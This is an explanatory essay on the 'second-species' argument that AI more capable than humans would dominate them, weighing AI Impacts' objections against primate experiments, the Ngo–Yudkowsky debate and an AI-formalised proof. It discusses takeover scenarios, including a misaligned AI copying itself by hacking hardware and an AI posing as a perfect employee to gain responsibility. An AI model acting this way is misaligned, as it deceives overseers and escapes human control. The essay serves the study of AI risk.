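# The second-species argument about AI and AI Impacts' objections to it

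## What is the second-species argument, and what did AI Impacts say against it?

According to the second-species argument, artificial intelligence more capable than humans would come to dominate us as we dominate other animals. The argument starts from the human–chimp analogy, which compares humans facing advanced AI to chimpanzees facing humans. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people choose to do, and the usual explanation is that people are cleverer. If people build something cleverer than themselves, their own survival should likewise come to depend mostly on what it chooses to do.

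Writers who worry about AI use the argument as a short case that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's influence over its future. Dominance here means that one group's wishes tend to prevail when they conflict with another's. For example, if people want a forest for farming and orangutans want it to live in, the people get it, and they don't have to hate orangutans or even think about them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans across nearly all of them.

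AI Impacts, a research group that works out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects and organises evidence and arguments about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* page, and Grace is its lead researcher. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, put ten lines of reasoning side by side on the group's blog, each as a few short steps with "selected counterarguments" underneath. The second-species argument has four steps:

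1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans are better at thinking and at coordinating with one another.
2. So if a new "species" comes along whose abilities surpass ours, it will end up dominating us just as we dominate other animals.
3. AI will in effect be a "species" of that kind.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Only step 1 is a claim about what has already happened. Step 2 generalises from that single case, since only one species has ever risen to this position. Step 3 is a forecast, and the quotation marks around "species" are Grace and Young's own. The conclusion stops a little short of catastrophe. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, the wiki page from which the blog post comes, counts anything that would "drastically limit human influence over the long-run future" as an existential risk, so AI that dominated us permanently would qualify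 even if nobody died. But how bad that would be depends on what the AI wanted, which the four steps don't address.

### Earlier statements of the idea

The worry is much older than its name. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which opponents of machinery fear that humans will end up ranking below machines as animals rank below humans. Alan Turing took up Butler's theme in a 1951 lecture, saying that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

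Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the modern version of the argument the "gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them. The problem is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell writes that if we knew only that a takeover was possible, the only plausible response would be to ban general-purpose, human-level AI, which he thinks would be unattractive and hard to enforce. He therefore looks for a specific reason why better AI might be bad, and gives what he calls the King Midas problem. People give machines objectives that leave out things they care about, and a capable enough machine achieves the objective at the expense of everything left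 out. For example, a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible might induce tumours in every living person, because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly separates what a superintelligence could do from what it would prefer. In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) says that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends far more on us than on them. He attributes this to "relatively minor changes" in the brain over the 250,000 generations since our last common ancestor, and treats technology as only the proximate cause of human success. In reply to the suggestion that we could simply switch off a dangerous AI, he asks why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never switched off humanity, though they had reasons to. His answer is that humans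 are intelligent adversaries who can foresee threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be better at that than we are. He considers the question of what it would prefer "trickier", because a highly intelligent system need not have a goal that humans would find worthwhile.

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, largely assumed that humans and machines would come into conflict. In his 2017 blog post "The Merge", he wrote that if two species both want to be the dominant one, "they are going to have conflict" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For*; the AI Impacts wiki dates the post to 2015). He thought the best outcome would be for humans and machines to merge into one team. Altman's premise is stronger than Bostrom's or Russell's because he assumes that machines would want dominance for its own sake. Russell explicitly doubts this and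 expects people to give machines dull goals, such as profit or user engagement.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument. In the opening essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith (2024) starts from a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it as an intuition pump, a picture that makes a worry vivid without proving it. In a slightly longer version, he adds that we could not stop superintelligent AIs whose goals conflicted with our interests. He also qualifies the popular comparison with aliens on their way to earth, since humans get to build the AIs.

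### Ngo's stricter version

The name "second species" for the argument comes from Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI safety, who also did the most to turn the picture into an argument that people could check. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, first gives the short version and then complains that it relies on "several vague concepts and intuitions". He replaces it with four claims, and says that without a concerted effort at prevention there is a significant chance that all of them come true:

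1. We will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned, which is to say that they will conflict with what humans want.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The two middle claims are additions to the bare analogy. They go unnoticed there because humans are ambitious animals whose wishes often clash with those of other species, so anyone who pictures AI in the human role has already pictured ambition and conflict. Ngo recognizes this in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, where he writes that human success took not only intelligence but also a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". The definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee such a drive.

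Ngo argues that many training environments reward AIs for pursuing goals, and that some of those goals will generalise into larger ones. He expects misalignment by default because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. He thinks misaligned AIs would gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination, but that this depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain their use, and how well humans cooperate.

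He also ranks the claims by how sure he is of each, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He is most confident that AIs will become much more intelligent than humans, and next most confident that misaligned AIs of this sort would gain control. Misalignment comes after that. He is least confident that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. In symbols, with P(2|1) standing for the probability of claim 2 given claim 1:

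P(1) ≥ P(4|1,2,3) ≥ P(3|1,2) ≥ P(2|1)

The chance that the whole argument is right is the product of these four numbers. Ngo gives no figures, but someone who put 80% on each claim would put about 41% on all four together. He says there is room for reasonable disagreement on every claim, and he worries that his case about goals relies too heavily on treating AIs like people. However, he doubts that anyone knows how to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

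Grace and Young cite Ngo, along with Russell, Bostrom and Carlsmith, as having "favorably discussed" the second-species argument. (Young gives each person an 80% chance of having endorsed it at the time.) But Ngo's four claims most closely resemble a different argument on their list, the one from "competent non-aligned agents", in which humans build goal-pursuing systems, fail to give them acceptable goals, and lose control of the future to them. Grace and Young in effect split Ngo's argument in two, putting the analogy under one heading and the goals under another. They therefore list the objection that AI's goals may not be harmful to people under the second heading, although it counts equally against Ngo's version of the second-species argument.

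### The counterarguments

Grace and Young list three objections to the second-species argument itself. First, humans plausibly dominate other species because they can communicate and store information "through culture and artifacts", not because of individual humans' cognitive abilities. Second, intelligence does not generally seem to go with dominance among animals. Elephants, for example, are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Third, differences in capability need not lead to extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but do not wipe them out, and most colonised countries have eventually become independent.

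The objection from culture distinguishes between individual intelligence (the mental ability of a single mind, apart from what it inherits from or shares with others) and cumulative culture (the knowledge, skills and tools that people pass on and improve over generations until they exceed anything one person could invent). It offers a rival explanation for the fact in step 1. The elephant example challenges the generalisation in step 2. The comparison with countries is odder, because the argument as Grace and Young state it ends in domination and never mentions extinction, so a defender could accept the whole objection and keep the conclusion. None of the three objections disputes step 3, the premise that AI would be a "species".

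Grace, Young and Josh Hart also wrote a separate wiki article, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which Grace last edited four days before the blog post appeared and which still carries a notice that it is incomplete. It differs from the blog post in ways that matter:

| | Blog post | Wiki article |
|---|---|---|
| Source of human dominance | Cognitive and coordination abilities | Cognitive abilities |
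| What follows for humans | AI dominates them | They lose control, and the future loses most of its value |
| Objection found only here | Powerful and weak countries | A calculator beats everyone at sums and dominates nobody |

The objection from culture is most damaging when the premise includes only "cognitive abilities", because culture is then a rival to a single cause. If the premise also includes coordination, it arguably already covers part of what the objector has in mind, which is people working together and sharing what they find out. The defender then has to show that AIs would be better than humans at coordinating as well as at thinking.

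The change in the conclusion, by contrast, makes the argument harder to support. The claim that the future would lose most of its value is much stronger than the claim that AI would get its way in conflicts, and it follows only if the AI would use its position badly. That depends on the AI's goals. The wiki article has no premise about goals, so its argument has a gap where Ngo put his two middle claims.

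The calculator example raises a problem with the term "cognitive abilities", which covers many things. Grace and her co-authors find it unclear which of them a species needs in order to dominate. The blog post doesn't raise this objection, although its phrase "abilities superior to those of humans" is even vaguer. The objection about countries also makes a weaker claim in the blog post than on the wiki page with the full list. The blog post says that differences in capability "don't necessarily lead to extinction", which a single counterexample is enough to establish. The wiki page says that large differences "don't empirically lead to extinction", a claim about the historical record that needs much more support.

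Grace and Young present these as selected counterarguments, not as a verdict. Grace gives her own view in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), an essay she wrote while working towards the wiki pages. The essay discusses the culture objection at much greater length and adds that an AI's power would depend on its affordances, meaning what a society lets it do, such as own property, earn wages, sign contracts or hold office. She warns that a gap in the case for risk is "not necessarily unfillable", and concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern" but that she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

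Grace and Young also did not count the second-species argument among the weakest on their list. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, Grace explains that they thought the weakest were the arguments from black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics. The piece describes informal polls in which each respondent read one of the arguments. When the polls included the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The second-species argument ranked somewhere in the middle. These results are weak evidence about the quality of the objections, since a dummy argument about AI and music production scored as the third most compelling.

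On LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, one reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* commented that the selected counterarguments "seem consistently bad to me" and suggested that the authors had not been talking to good critics. The reader gave no reasons for dismissing the objections about culture, elephants and countries, but did offer objections that had held up better, all of them to other arguments on the list. The one closest to the second-species argument is that today's models learn from human writing and already have a sophisticated understanding of human motives, which bears on Ngo's claim about misalignment.

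## Did humans come to dominate chimpanzees through intelligence or through culture?

Grace thinks humans came to dominate chimpanzees mostly through culture, in the wide sense of everything that people get from living among other people. Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Fetching a single pot of water could take Alice a whole day of hard work, whereas Bob can order drinks from overseas, as well as furniture, electronics and information. A great deal of intelligence went into Bob's situation, but almost all of it came from Alice and everyone who lived between them and passed on what they had worked out.

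Bob can also coordinate with others much more easily. Alice can hope for an occasional meeting of several tribes at best, while Bob has banks and instant messaging. Grace leaves open whether this advantage also ultimately comes from intelligence, because her argument only requires that the power not come from individual intelligence.

If she is right, an AI as clever as one human, with nothing else to draw on, should do about as well as Alice. Grace says such a mind would produce "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". An AI that had joined a modern society would do much better, but it would still face a limit. Someone twice as clever as everybody else earns more and can buy a larger share of the available technology, but it is the same technology that anyone can buy. One person adds almost nothing to the total stock of technology, and someone twice as clever still adds almost nothing.

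Grace thinks that people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent superior weapons are confusing a human with a human society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and when John von Neumann, a legendary mathematician, joined it, he "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She estimates that they are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

That factor applies to work that many people can share out, and Grace recognises in a footnote that some work is different. If the best mathematicians can only solve problems up to level 9 in difficulty, humanity can't solve a level 10 problem however many mathematicians it has, so the first AI to solve one overtakes the best human and all of humanity at the same moment. She also says that her argument does not rule out rapid progress by many AI systems that are together more capable than a large number of people. It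 counts against a lone AI genius in a box, which is only one way AI could come to dominate.

For the historical claim, Grace points to *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which she says she hadn't read. Henrich argues that humans became more successful than other apes because they learn from one another so well that useful practices improve over many lifetimes, often without anyone understanding why they work. He gives the example of European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for generations. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the locals, but they didn't know how to find and prepare the food.

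### Experiments on apes and children

If humans have more general intelligence than apes, they should beat apes by a similar margin at every kind of mental task. If humans instead specialise in learning from others, young children should beat apes at social tasks and do about as well as apes at everything else. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Every participant did the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward and judging which of two quantities was larger. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

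| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The results fit the second prediction well, and the widest gap is in learning from a demonstration, which cumulative culture depends on. But the children also beat both apes at three physical tasks that required reasoning about causes before acting, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be especially good at understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to what the second-species argument assumes.

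The children were also only a quarter of the age of the chimpanzees, which were ten years old on average. The two groups' equal performance on the physical tasks is therefore weak evidence about how an adult human who grew up without any culture would compare with an adult chimpanzee, and testing that directly would be unethical.

Studies of other animals also cast some doubt on what the tests measure. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored largely like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either ravens and baboons are about as intelligent as chimpanzees, or the tests are bad at detecting differences in general intelligence. The second possibility would make the tie between children and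 chimpanzees weaker evidence than it looks, though the gap on the social tasks would still need explaining.

A second experiment directly tested whether groups build on what their members discover. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

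After 30 hours, 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and another 4 the second. After 53 hours, only two capuchins had reached the second stage. After two and a half hours, 15 of 35 children aged three and four had reached the third. In other chimpanzee groups, the researchers trained one female to work the whole box in front of the rest, but this made little difference.

The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 times when one child told another what to do and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker. They saw no such teaching or giving among the chimpanzees or capuchins. All 15 children who reached the third stage had been taught, had received gifts or had mostly copied what others did, whereas 7 of the 8 who completed no stage had no such support.

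Dean and colleagues never tested children on their own, as *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* points out, so their study can't show whether the children succeeded because they had each other. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* describes the missing test, in which children could reach the last stage alone. This counts against the objection from culture. If a small child can work out alone a box that almost no chimpanzee solved, even with an expert to watch, then the two species seem to differ in individual intelligence as well, at least for problems of this sort.

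The primatologist Victoria Horner also questions the sharing. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, she wonders whether the children would have shared so readily if they had been working for sweets, and she doubts that the experiment shows cumulative culture to be completely absent in chimpanzees. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch argues from more than 30 years of fieldwork that some chimpanzee techniques, such as cracking nuts and extracting honey from underground nests, look like the product of successive improvements. However, nobody watched the improvements happen, so the history is inferred from differences between groups.

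Experiments published in 2024 narrowed the gap between humans and other animals a little further by showing that other animals can learn things from each other that they don't discover for themselves. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 sanctuary chimpanzees a food dispenser for three months, and none of them managed to work it. After the researchers trained a demonstrator in each group, 14 of the others learned to use it. Bridges and colleagues found something similar with a two-step puzzle in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. Neither experiment showed the animals improving what they had learned, as people have done for thousands of years.

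### The reply that culture depends on the brain

A defender of the second-species argument can accept that human power comes from culture and ask why chimpanzees never built one. Comparing Alice and Bob doesn't help answer that question, because it explains only why Bob is more powerful than Alice, and Alice already has a human brain that lets her talk, teach and copy. The gap between the two of them and a chimpanzee may still come from a difference in mental ability.

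The experiments give this reply some support, since teaching, verbal instruction and accurate copying are all cognitive abilities. So is the ability to give up a working method for a better one, without which a species would accumulate little culture. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) tested this ability in 167 children aged three to five. Most of the children who first learned an inefficient way to open a puzzle box switched after seeing a more efficient one, unlike chimpanzees in earlier studies.

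But it isn't clear whether intelligence or culture came first. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses whether abilities such as teaching caused cumulative culture or resulted from it, and *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that culture accumulates through social transmission itself, without any special mental abilities. Henrich thinks causation runs both ways, because once a stock of useful knowledge existed, natural selection favoured brains that were better at absorbing it, and those brains added to the stock.

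On balance, the reply seems right about chimpanzees, but it means the defender also has to show that AIs would be better than humans at learning from others and adding to what they learn, as well as at thinking and coordinating.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on the leap from ape to human

People use the human–chimp analogy to support two claims. One is that a species with superior abilities ends up dominating the others, which is the second-species argument. The other is that small changes in brains can produce sudden leaps in ability, so AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it before anyone could react. A person can accept either claim without the other. Ngo defends the first, but in 2021 he argued against the second in a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone.

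Yudkowsky points out that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and seem to work in much the same way, yet humans went to the moon. He concludes that a modest change in how a mind works can enormously increase what it can do.

Ngo draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same similarity. He argues that if human and chimpanzee brains are so alike, and evolution had so little time to change them, we should prefer an explanation that doesn't require a big change in how they work. His explanation is that humans have bigger brains, grow up in a rich culture, and have a set of small adaptations, mostly in motivation and attention, that make them much better at learning from others. For example, infants fix on language and mimic what they see.

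Knowledge accumulates only if each generation copies the last one accurately enough, and no species before humans did. Selection therefore only weakly favoured apes that could use their intelligence to develop technology, because they had no existing technology to build on. Once copying became accurate enough, culture began to grow, and selection for the ability to use it became much stronger. On this account, the leap was a one-off gain from combining abilities that had previously served other purposes. AIs can't make the same gain later, because developers train them on human language and culture from the start.

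Ngo says his view implies that chimpanzees with human-like motivation to learn and cooperate, raised in a human culture, could do a range of mostly manual jobs. He finds the results from Washoe and other chimpanzees raised in human families moderately impressive but very uncertain. More surprisingly, his view implies that a species no more intelligent than chimpanzees, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to survival in the wild, would be better than humans at scientific research. By the same logic, an AI trained only to answer questions would struggle to act in the world. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, didn't find this last step intuitive, because predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than living in a chimpanzee troop and doing science.

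Yudkowsky objected to the last step too. He thinks an AI that produces good plans is hardly different from one that carries them out, because someone only has to connect its outputs to a motor. On the main question, he agreed that a system has to understand patterns more abstractly to memorise more of them, but saw no guarantee that the understanding of systems built like GPT would keep deepening until it matched that of humans. He said he had a detailed picture of what such systems lacked but wouldn't publish it, because a correct account would help people build AGI. That may be a good reason not to publish, but it means others can't assess his account.

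Carl Shulman, who also works on the long-run effects of AI, objected that even if the cultural leap can't happen again, there may be other thresholds. Long chains of reasoning may involve one, because a slightly lower error rate at each step can make the whole chain much more likely to succeed. For example, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. Shulman thought such gains could matter in programming, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and that AIs might also develop new forms of culture that wouldn't work for humans. Ngo's explanation of the past doesn't exclude either possibility.

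A related dispute is whether AI developers could overlook a simple improvement, just as evolution went a long time without producing culture. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* observes that chimpanzees have good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. *Are there simple changes to chimps*, a comment on that post, replies that simple changes that would have fixed this almost certainly existed, given that humans evolved. The dispute then depends on whether people deliberately looking for such changes in AI would miss them. If they wouldn't, improvements should arrive steadily rather than all at once.

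Grace shares Ngo's doubts about sudden leaps in AI. She points out that some differences between humans and other primates may help with communication, and that we could learn little about AI from those. She adds that researchers needn't discover a powerful insight just as their systems reach human level. But if she and Ngo are right, humanity mainly gains time. A second species could still overtake ours gradually, over thirty years for example, so Ngo can reject sudden leaps and continue to defend the second-species argument.

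### What AIs would inherit

Grace doesn't conclude from her objection that AIs will be less dangerous than people fear, even though they are newcomers to human culture. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans both at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating. If so, they are "probably in an even better position to compete with humans" than the story about individual intelligence suggests. Her objection would then correct the explanation of human dominance without lowering the estimated risk from AI, and might even raise it.

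Grace has two reservations. The first is that some of what people inherit isn't written down. They pick up habits by living with others, and they use objects that have knowledge built into them. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from its designers' thinking without necessarily knowing what they knew, and someone who has only read the internet knows even less. She expects AIs to be able to get this kind of information too, if people give them the same opportunities as humans, so this reservation largely depends on the second.

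The second is about affordances. How much power Bob gets from his society depends on whether he has a job, whether anyone listens to him, and whether he is a citizen or the president. People can withhold all of this from an AI. They may never pay it, since it doesn't need wages to do the work it was trained for, and if it has an owner, the proceeds go to the owner. Without legal rights, it would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. Grace also thinks a moderately superhuman AI would have no more reason to build up a private stock of technology than a household does today, since both could contribute to the shared stock. An AI that writes advertisements might slip in a few words that serve its own ends, but it would gain power slowly that way.

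This is a better reason for comfort than the point about culture, since chimpanzees never had the chance to decide what humans would be allowed to do. But withholding affordances from AIs protects people only while they keep doing it. Grace imagines a world in which AIs own nothing and can't vote but are very persuasive, so there is a constant risk that someone will willingly hand them power. An AI that works through a human owner can also use the owner's bank account and reputation without having its own. Grace concludes only that AIs of around human level would not destroy the world immediately or gain power as easily as one might imagine. She writes that they might still take power in the long run if nothing else changed.

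### A society's work in 24 days

Recent work in mathematics offers a test of her claim that achievements on the scale of a society need something on the scale of a society. The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is a very clear case of cumulative culture. About 100 mathematicians proved the list complete in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat it as an example of mathematics as a collaboration across countries and generations.

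In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the whole proof that a computer can check. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every logical step. The agents were translating an argument that people had already found, so it is fairer to compare the 24 days with earlier translations than with the decades that the original proof took. *AI writes nearly a million lines of code* (Han Yangmei, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, says that 15 people needed six years to formalise one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem. It also describes a team that used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in about seven months. As late as September, one member of that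 team thought that the full classification was still a very long way off.

A group of AI agents can now do, in under a month, work that would have taken a large team of specialists many years. This fits Grace's model better than it fits the picture of a lone superhuman genius, because many agents worked in parallel on a shared stock of knowledge. But it also makes the model much less reassuring. If such work takes a society, but a company can assemble a small one out of software, then the factor of a hundred thousand offers much less protection than it did when the only way to get more minds was to recruit more people.

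The agents added little to human knowledge compared with what they took from it. Cureton and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents worked from 715 papers and books and an initial blueprint. But the work also turned up 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record, the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and it produced a new result in group theory.

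The case shows no sign of AIs gaining power for themselves. People chose the problem and directed the work, and the project's page credits 31 of them by name. The proof became part of public mathematical knowledge and Axiom received the credit, much as Grace predicted for AIs that have abilities but no affordances.

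## Does greater intelligence bring dominance, and does dominance bring extinction?

AI Impacts objects that elephants are cleverer than insects but don't dominate them. Grace used gnats as the example in 2022, the AI Impacts wiki uses moths, and the blog post uses beetles. Grace adds that elephants don't obviously have more control over the environment than gnats do.

Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't dominate them, so the cleverer of two species doesn't always dominate the other. The second-species argument doesn't assume that it does. Its premise about history is that human abilities gave humans control, which the elephant example doesn't contradict. But a defender needs a reason why AI's abilities would give it control, as human abilities did, when elephants' abilities did not. One possible reason is that intelligence brings little power until a species can plan far ahead, invent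 new tools and keep what it has learned, and then brings a great deal. Elephants would then fail to dominate gnats because neither species has reached that threshold.

Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to the argument, gives a better example than the elephant. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. If there is a threshold of intelligence above which a species gains that kind of control, it must lie somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, and humans are the only living species to have crossed it.

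The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, shows how much depends on the single case of humans. He asked how often an unusually intelligent species drives others to extinction. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, but as far as he knows, no other ape or monkey has ever caused an extinction. He therefore also divided the human figures by the number of great ape species (eight) and by the number of primate species (about 450).

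| Share of species lost | Humans only | Average per great ape species | Average per primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna, after humans arrived | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after humans arrived | 34% | 4% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

Readers who think humans alone have crossed a threshold should use the column for humans. Those who think intelligence matters by degrees should average over the apes or the primates, which lowers the estimate by a factor of up to 450. The historical record can't show which view is right, because every loss in the table comes from the same species.

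The threshold is more than a pattern fitted to one data point, because we can also see how humans win. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo names large-scale coordination and the development of new technology as two routes from general intelligence to power. Both helped humans take control of the world and contributed to later shifts in power such as the industrial revolution.

It also creates a problem for the defender. Humans have crossed the threshold too, so both sides of a contest with AI would be above it, whereas chimpanzees were below it. Perhaps crossing the threshold brings most of the advantage, and going further adds less. The closest case among animals is the Neanderthals, who made tools, used fire, and disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. But researchers disagree about why they disappeared and whether they were any less intelligent.

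Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, for example, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. This shows that a species doesn't need intelligence to destroy others, but it is compatible with the second-species argument's claim that enough intelligence brings dominance. The plants also aren't a reassuring example, since they ruined the conditions that other species depended on without having any goals.

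### What the calculator shows

The calculator objection is right that surpassing humans at some mental task, such as sums or chess, isn't enough for dominance. A defender can reply that the relevant abilities are the ones Ngo names, coordinating on a large scale and inventing technology. That reply seems fair, but it makes the premise about AI more demanding, because surpassing humans on most tests is no longer enough if the tests leave out those abilities.

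Grace argues that we should compare advanced AI with humans who have the best available tools, including AI tools. An AI that made art on its own initiative would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She expects AI agents to keep an advantage in quick, frequent tasks, because using a tool is clumsier than using one's own mind. For a big financial decision, though, the time it takes to get out a calculator hardly matters. One reader of her essay replied that if an AI is better than a human, then two AIs together should beat a human and an AI together. This seems right once AIs are better at everything that matters, including choosing what to do. Until then, better AI tools also make humans harder to dominate.

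### Power among humans

Contests between people are in one way better evidence than contests between species, because people are all on the same side of any threshold. Grace thinks this evidence counts against the argument. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies, a reputation for being trustworthy and not facing discrimination. The argument assumes that a large enough advantage in intelligence outweighs all of these, and she knows of no reason to believe that.

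Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130, which is higher than about 98% of people's, apparently earn "very roughly" $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Even the top figure wouldn't give anyone much control over others. Elected politicians are apparently only slightly cleverer than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace also observes that people more often become very rich and famous by displaying their intelligence, as writers and comedians do, than by using it to make decisions about the world, as scientists and engineers do. She allows that this may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

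But average earnings are weak evidence about the people who hold the most power. Another reader of the essay suggested that most of the very highest earners probably have IQs above 130, a range that studies seldom measure. The reader gave no evidence, and Grace's figures don't rule it out.

One could also reply that humans are so similar in ability that we can't learn anything about a much larger gap by comparing them. Grace answers that in chess, the range of human skill is large compared with the range below it. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, according to guesses on an internet forum. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997.

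But the ratings also show what a gap of that size does in a real contest. Under the standard formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. For a gap of 2,000 points, that is about one win in 100,000 games. In chess, then, a difference within the human range already amounts to total dominance. What Grace's examples suggest is that life isn't much like chess. An IQ test may not measure the skills that bring power, and other people can form alliances against anyone who becomes too powerful. A clever person also has only one body and the same 24 hours a day as everybody else.

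AIs may not share that last limitation. Ngo doubts that a modern human who went back to the stone age with all our scientific knowledge could take over the world. Such a person could be in only one place at a time, couldn't travel or send messages quickly, and could easily die in an accident. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has trained one has enough to run many copies. Ngo expects that a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could make thousands of copies of itself by buying or hacking the hardware. The evidence from IQ and earnings, like Grace's argument from culture, therefore counts mainly against dominance by a lone AI, not by thousands working together.

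### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leading AI research at Meta, wrote in 2023 that equating intelligence with dominance was the main fallacy in the debate about AI and existential risk. Like Grace, he said that the smartest people aren't the ones who dominate others. More importantly, in his view, they aren't the ones who want to. Evolution gave some social animals, including chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, a drive to dominate. Orangutans, which are very clever but not social, lack it. LeCun expects people to design AIs that resemble a politician's staff, who are often smarter than their boss but don't want the job.

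He is right that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. But he uses "dominance" to mean rank within a group, as biologists usually do. The second-species argument only requires that one side get its way, as people do when they clear the orangutans' forest. An AI could get its way over humans like this even if its aim had nothing to do with rank.

The comparison with staff also assumes, without showing it, that people will know how to build AIs that reliably want what their employers want. Even human assistants don't always stay in that role; Stalin built his power from an administrative post in the party. An AI that wanted more control would have good reason to behave like a perfect employee for as long as people kept giving it more responsibility.

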